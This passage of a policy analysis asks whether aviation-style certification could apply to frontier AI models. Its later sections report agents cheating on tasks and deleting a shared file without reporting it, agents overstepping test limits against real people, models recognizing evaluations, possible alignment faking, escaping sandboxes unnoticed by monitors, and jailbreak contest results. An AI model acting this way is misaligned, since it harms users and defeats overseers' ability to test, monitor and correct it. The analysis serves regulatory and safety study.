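| Tests of cyberattack skills | redo with the new tools and computing limit | programming skills have probably improved |
| Tests of help with biological weapons | run short tests first, then redo in full if needed | the new training was on another subject, but extra computing may help |
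| Tests for deception and loss of control | redo | further training can change the model's behavior |
| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | redo | a safeguard that worked on version 4 may fail on version 4.1 |
| Outside evaluation | redo for cyberattacks and loss of control, at least | these risks have changed most |
| Written justification | revise every claim that relied on outdated evidence | the old conclusion applied to version 4 |

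The developer might be able to skip the outside evaluation for biological weapons. The code allows this for a particular risk if the new version scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an already assessed model, apart from negligible differences, and there is no other reason to expect a material increase in that risk. Version 4.1 would probably not meet these conditions for cyberattacks.

The outside teams' evaluations would take about four weeks if done in parallel. A correction to how the model formats dates, by contrast, would be a minor change. The developer could run a standard set of automated tests, record the new configuration and release it the same day.

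Many minor changes can add up to a major one. If ten updates each raised a model's score on a cyberattack test by one point, any one of them might look insignificant. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one they assessed in full.

In the three states, the developer would use its own criteria to decide whether version 4.1 was substantially modified. If it was, the developer would publish new summaries by the release date. The next Illinois audit could find that the developer had misapplied its criteria, but perhaps not until months after release.

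### The case against borrowing from aviation

One objection is that aviation standards take so long to write that a standard for frontier models developed at the same pace would be obsolete before it was issued. ED-324/ARP6983, for example, has been in development since 2019 and still has not been issued.

This is a good reason not to fix detailed test methods in law, but it is a weaker argument against requiring incident reports or version records, which do not depend on a technical standard. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. The objection is more serious for common risk tiers and independent reviews. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but auditing the safety of frontier models has little established practice. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the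 field has roughly a year and a half before the 2028 start date to build the necessary expertise.

Another objection is that regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. The clearest example is Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA allowed Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. During development, Boeing changed the flight-control software later involved in both crashes so that it could move the horizontal tail about 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about this software to assess Boeing's work independently. A congressional investigation later cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did approval work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

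AI regulators could depend on developers even more, because developers employ many of the experts and control access to their models. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness because the developer chooses the auditor each year and could replace a strict one, although the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The state could reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by assigning them or requiring multi-year contracts.

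The 737 MAX is still a weak argument against regulating frontier developers. They already make most of the decisions that the FAA delegated to Boeing, usually without a regulator that can overrule them before release. Delegation can also be improved. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

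The crashes are also a reason for stricter control of changes. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a modification of an aircraft first approved in 1967, and the panel recommended that authorities evaluate each change by its effect on the whole aircraft. For a frontier model, this would mean testing new training, tools and computing limits together, because changes that are each safe alone may be unsafe in combination.

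## Which provisions rest on assumptions that frontier models break?

The developer of a frontier model could report near misses and keep exact version records no matter how the model behaves. Aviation's more technical provisions are harder to transfer because they depend on assumptions about the product. Six of these assumptions hold for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks but fail, to different degrees, for frontier models.

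| Assumption | Provision that needs it | Why it holds for a collision-avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can state the intended function | approval against an intended function, by the FAA or EASA | the network has to choose one of five advisories, and a table gives the right one |
| They can bound the operating domain | the operational design domain (ODD) | each network has five numerical inputs with known ranges |
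| Test data represent use | EASA's data requirements and all statistical bounds | a simulator can generate encounters in realistic proportions |
| The approved system stays fixed | configuration control | engineers freeze the weights before approval |
| Users are trained and not hostile | human-factors objectives, and safety analyses that count on the crew | the remote pilot has training and wants to avoid a collision |
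| The system acts the same in tests and in use | every provision that relies on tests | the network receives the same five numbers in a simulator as in flight |

### A product without a single function

EASA suggests in its September 2026 conference paper that authorities begin by asking what task a system supports and which uses are prohibited. The developer of a frontier model can list prohibited uses but has no good answer about the task, because customers buy the model for tasks that the developer never listed.

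Giving the model one task solves only part of the problem, since an AI agent can complete a task in a way that nobody wanted. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The task's author had not thought to rule out this way of freeing space.

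Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. The wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, though no model avoided it entirely. The rate in everyday work may be lower if Gray Swan chose scenarios with tempting shortcuts, or higher if agents find shortcuts the testers did not look for.

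An obvious fix is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this by giving 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to, though some of these increases could be due to chance because each model attempted only 23 tasks per condition.

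### Open-ended use and unrealistic tests

Engineers can describe the operational design domain (ODD) of a collision-avoidance network in detail. EASA requires an ODD but gives developers little help in writing one, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) offers a method that records the operating conditions in tables. For a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same use.

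A frontier model's inputs are much harder to describe, because no short list of conditions covers everything that people might ask it. Engineers can describe what a runway camera sees by listing conditions such as altitude, distance and weather, and EASA accepts an ODD for such a camera. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of possible inputs alone. A request of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, though most would be nonsense, and a camera image can take even more.

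Without a stated boundary, it is also unclear when the model should stop answering. The European Cockpit Association warned in Halldale that AI systems at the limits of their operational design domain (ODD) may invent solutions without telling the user. A landing aid can switch itself off when an image looks unlike its training data, but customers often want a frontier model to handle unusual requests.

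For an agent, the domain also includes everything it can act on. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how AISI designs tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had made these changes. Restricting access limits what agents can act on, but it also makes the test less like a real attack.

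Tests can differ from real use in less visible ways. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems with information that would not be available in the real situation. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks under the basic instructions but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity study tried to get around the rules, even though each task had a defined path to the solution.

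How cheating on a test affects safety depends on what the test is for. An inflated score overstates the danger when a developer is arguing that a model is too weak to help attackers, which is a cautious error, but it overstates the model's reliability when a customer wants to know whether it can do a job. Reviewers can read the transcripts and remove the cheated passes, as NIST and Kouremetis did. They still need test tasks that resemble what customers will ask for, which is hard because customers keep finding new uses.

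### Frequent new versions

Freezing a frontier model is technically possible, and most frontier models are already learned AI in the FAA's sense because they stay fixed between releases. The problem is how often developers release new ones. Gray Swan lists three Gemini 4 models from Google dated November 10, 12 and 18, 2026, and two GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI dated November 17. The models are separate products, but a customer who switches to the newest one can no longer rely on tests of the old one.

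Findings about a whole generation of models can also go out of date. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what this reasoning contained, which makes it better evidence of what they are doing. By December, AISI found that newer models had more control. A safety argument that relied on the March finding would have needed revision within nine months.

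Even with frozen weights, a model can behave very differently under different instructions. In Kouremetis's study, a change of wording cut cheating by about three-quarters. The approved configuration would therefore have to include the standing instructions, tools and filters as well as the model. EASA told Halldale that it expects updates to be controlled and documented. Developers of frontier models could do the same, but their updates would be slower.

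### Users who want the system to fail

EASA's human-factors objectives concern trained users who want the flight to go well, but a frontier model open to the public will have some users who want it to do harm. EASA has separate objectives for information security.

Gray Swan ran a contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 participants tried to make AI models break their safety rules. They sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 percent succeeded. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke its rules in 0.3 percent of attempts, and the least resistant did so in 11.4 percent.

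The attempts were not independent. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each, presumably because a method that works once can work again. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.3 percent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do, or to how a weapon will perform against an opponent who knows what causes errors in its network.

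Safeguards are improving. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours is not much protection if the first person to succeed can publish the method. A developer can also limit its riskiest features to customers it has checked, which is closer to aviation's practice of licensing pilots.

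### Models that recognize tests

A collision-avoidance network cannot distinguish a simulator from a flight, because it receives only five numbers. Some conventional products can detect a test, such as the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to reduce their emissions in the laboratory. In flight software, traceability helps prevent this, because a reviewer who found code that checks for test conditions would ask which requirement it served. Nobody can trace a frontier model's weights to requirements in this way.

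A frontier model also receives many more clues that it is being tested, such as the wording of a task or details that look artificial. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

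A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use, but if it doesn't, the measured failure rate can be far from the real one. For example, a model might misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks but recognize nine out of ten tests and behave perfectly in those. Testers would then measure a rate of about 0.1 percent, and running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1 percent.

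There is some evidence that models behave differently when observed. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A related problem could arise in training if a model notices that training rewards an answer it believes is wrong. The model might give that answer only to keep training from changing its goals, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

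So far, the main safeguard has been to monitor what models do and write while they work. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to monitor models as central to OpenAI's safety cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

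One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers ask them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated computer environments with weak protection. Newer models more often escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

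These results come from tests in which the models were given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models behave this way in ordinary use. In the escape experiment, Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in most runs, even with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

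Recorded incidents are somewhat more reassuring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in these cases managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. OpenAI has reported agents that tried to alter their own activity records, but METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its recorded reasoning.

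Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes. Developers use both to make models more capable, so this safeguard will probably keep weakening as models improve. The monitor is also often a frontier model itself and may share some of the agent's faults.

### Which failures could better methods fix?

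Three of the six assumptions fail in principle for a general-purpose model that anyone can use. Researchers cannot completely list the functions or define the operating domain of a product that people buy to handle unlisted tasks. Some users will also always be hostile. Better safeguards can make their attacks less successful, but only restricting access can keep them out.

The assumption that the system stays fixed fails because developers choose to keep changing their models. A developer could freeze a model and its instructions for years, as aircraft makers do with their systems, but it would fall behind its competitors.

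The other two assumptions fail mainly because of present methods. Developers could draw tests from real requests and review the results for cheating. Wang and colleagues mention monitoring a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs, which could reduce reliance on what the model writes. But one limit will probably remain, because testers cannot let a model carry out a real attack on a power grid. A test of whether it would do so will always differ from reality in some way, and a capable model might notice.

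### Certifying the application instead of the model

Supporters of aviation-style certification have a strong reply to these objections, which is that nobody needs to certify a frontier model. Aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment, not every possible use of the processors inside them. An applicant doesn't have to show that the same processor could safely run a video game. Similarly, a company could freeze one version of a frontier model, give it one task, restrict who can use it, and ask a regulator to approve only that product.

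This approach deals well with the assumptions that fail in principle, because a narrow product can have a stated function, a bounded domain and known users. It also makes tests harder for the model to recognize. If engineers record everything the model receives during a flight and replay it later, nothing in the input shows that the second run is a test. Engineers can replay only situations that have already occurred, so they would still have to simulate rare emergencies.

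A company can also check the model's output instead of relying on it. EASA suggests that a software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what it produces. By the same reasoning, an unproven model could propose a flight plan if conventional software checked the plan against every applicable limit. This works only when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

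The comparison with processors is limited, however, because a processor carries out instructions that engineers can read, whereas a model's behavior in its one approved task comes from the same weights as all its other abilities. Filters can block some unwanted output, but developers have no reliable way to remove the abilities behind it. EASA's request that developers prepare to deactivate unused functions would therefore be hard to meet.

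Approving narrow products built on a frontier model also does little to reduce the model's greatest risks, because its public version remains just as dangerous. The state laws and the EU code focus on dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These come mainly from the general-purpose model and from agents with broad access to computers.

### A language model in the cockpit

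A company might install a frozen language model on an airliner, with no internet connection, to answer the crew's questions when something breaks. After a hydraulic failure, for example, a pilot might ask which checklist applies and how much runway the airplane now needs.

In a cautious design, the model only interprets the question and never writes a number or an instruction. Conventional software then displays the checklist word for word from the approved manual and calculates the landing distance. The screen shows the fault, weight and runway condition used in the calculation, so the pilot can correct them.

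| Assumption | What this design achieves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function | the model matches each question to a checklist or calculation | whether it chooses the right one |
| Bounded domain | the faults, checklists and calculations are on finite lists | how crews will phrase questions under stress |
| Representative tests | simulator sessions can supply realistic questions | how well these match real emergencies, which are rare |
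| Fixed system | the company can freeze the model, instructions and manual together | how much to retest when the manual changes |
| Trained, well-meaning users | airline pilots have training and want to land safely | whether they will rely on it too much |
| Same behavior in tests | engineers can replay recorded inputs exactly | whether the model recognizes simulated emergencies |

Suppose crews ask the assistant one question per flight hour, and it gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions. If acting on a wrong answer would be a major failure condition, which has a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, crews could miss no more than one wrong answer in 100. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to give crews about 300 wrong answers in a simulator and see them catch every one, which is feasible. If the failure condition were hazardous, crews could miss only one in 10,000, and the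 test would need about 30,000 wrong answers.

The simulator would probably overstate how well pilots catch errors, because people also behave differently in tests. A pilot who meets several wrong answers in one session will stay alert for more. In service, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see fewer than one wrong answer a year on average and could easily stop checking. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

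The cautious design could probably satisfy most of aviation's assumptions for a function with limited consequences, but it gives up much of what makes a language model useful. Conventional software could choose many of the checklists directly from the aircraft's warning messages. Crews would gain more from an assistant that could discuss whether to divert, weighing the weather, the fuel and a sick passenger. The company would have no finite list to check that assistant's answers against, and would again have trouble stating its function and bounding its domain. The application-level reply works best for products that use little of the model's generality.

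Developers are already interested in the more ambitious kind of assistant. AVweb reports that Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition EASA held in September 2026. The system helps crews organize information, compare options and identify uncertainty, while the pilot makes the decision. It is unclear whether the system uses a language model, and being a finalist is not approval.

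### What EASA says about generative AI

EASA has said little so far about how a company could certify such an assistant. The second issue of its Concept Paper covers only machine learning, including deep learning. It classes generative AI that uses large language models as hybrid AI, which is outside that scope. Without this classification, an applicant might assume that the existing objectives apply, because a language model is itself a deep neural network.

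The 2025 rulemaking proposal also does not yet cover generative AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning, hybrid AI and generative AI. The proposal reportedly excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact, which would probably rule out a language model that advises on diversions. It might not rule out the cautious checklist assistant, if EASA agreed that the impact of a wrong match was low enough.

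EASA announced in June 2026 that the draft third issue of the Concept Paper completes the technical scope of its current roadmap, but the announcement does not mention generative AI. In September, EASA's conference paper still listed large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its AI Days event, where one session covered research on them.

As of December 5, 2026, EASA is not known to have published objectives specific to generative AI. A company seeking to certify the checklist assistant now would have to agree on project-specific requirements with EASA. It would also need evidence of how another company trained the model, probably partly with reinforcement learning, which the 2025 proposal does not cover. If the model's developer refused to disclose its training data, the applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept tests of the finished assistant instead.
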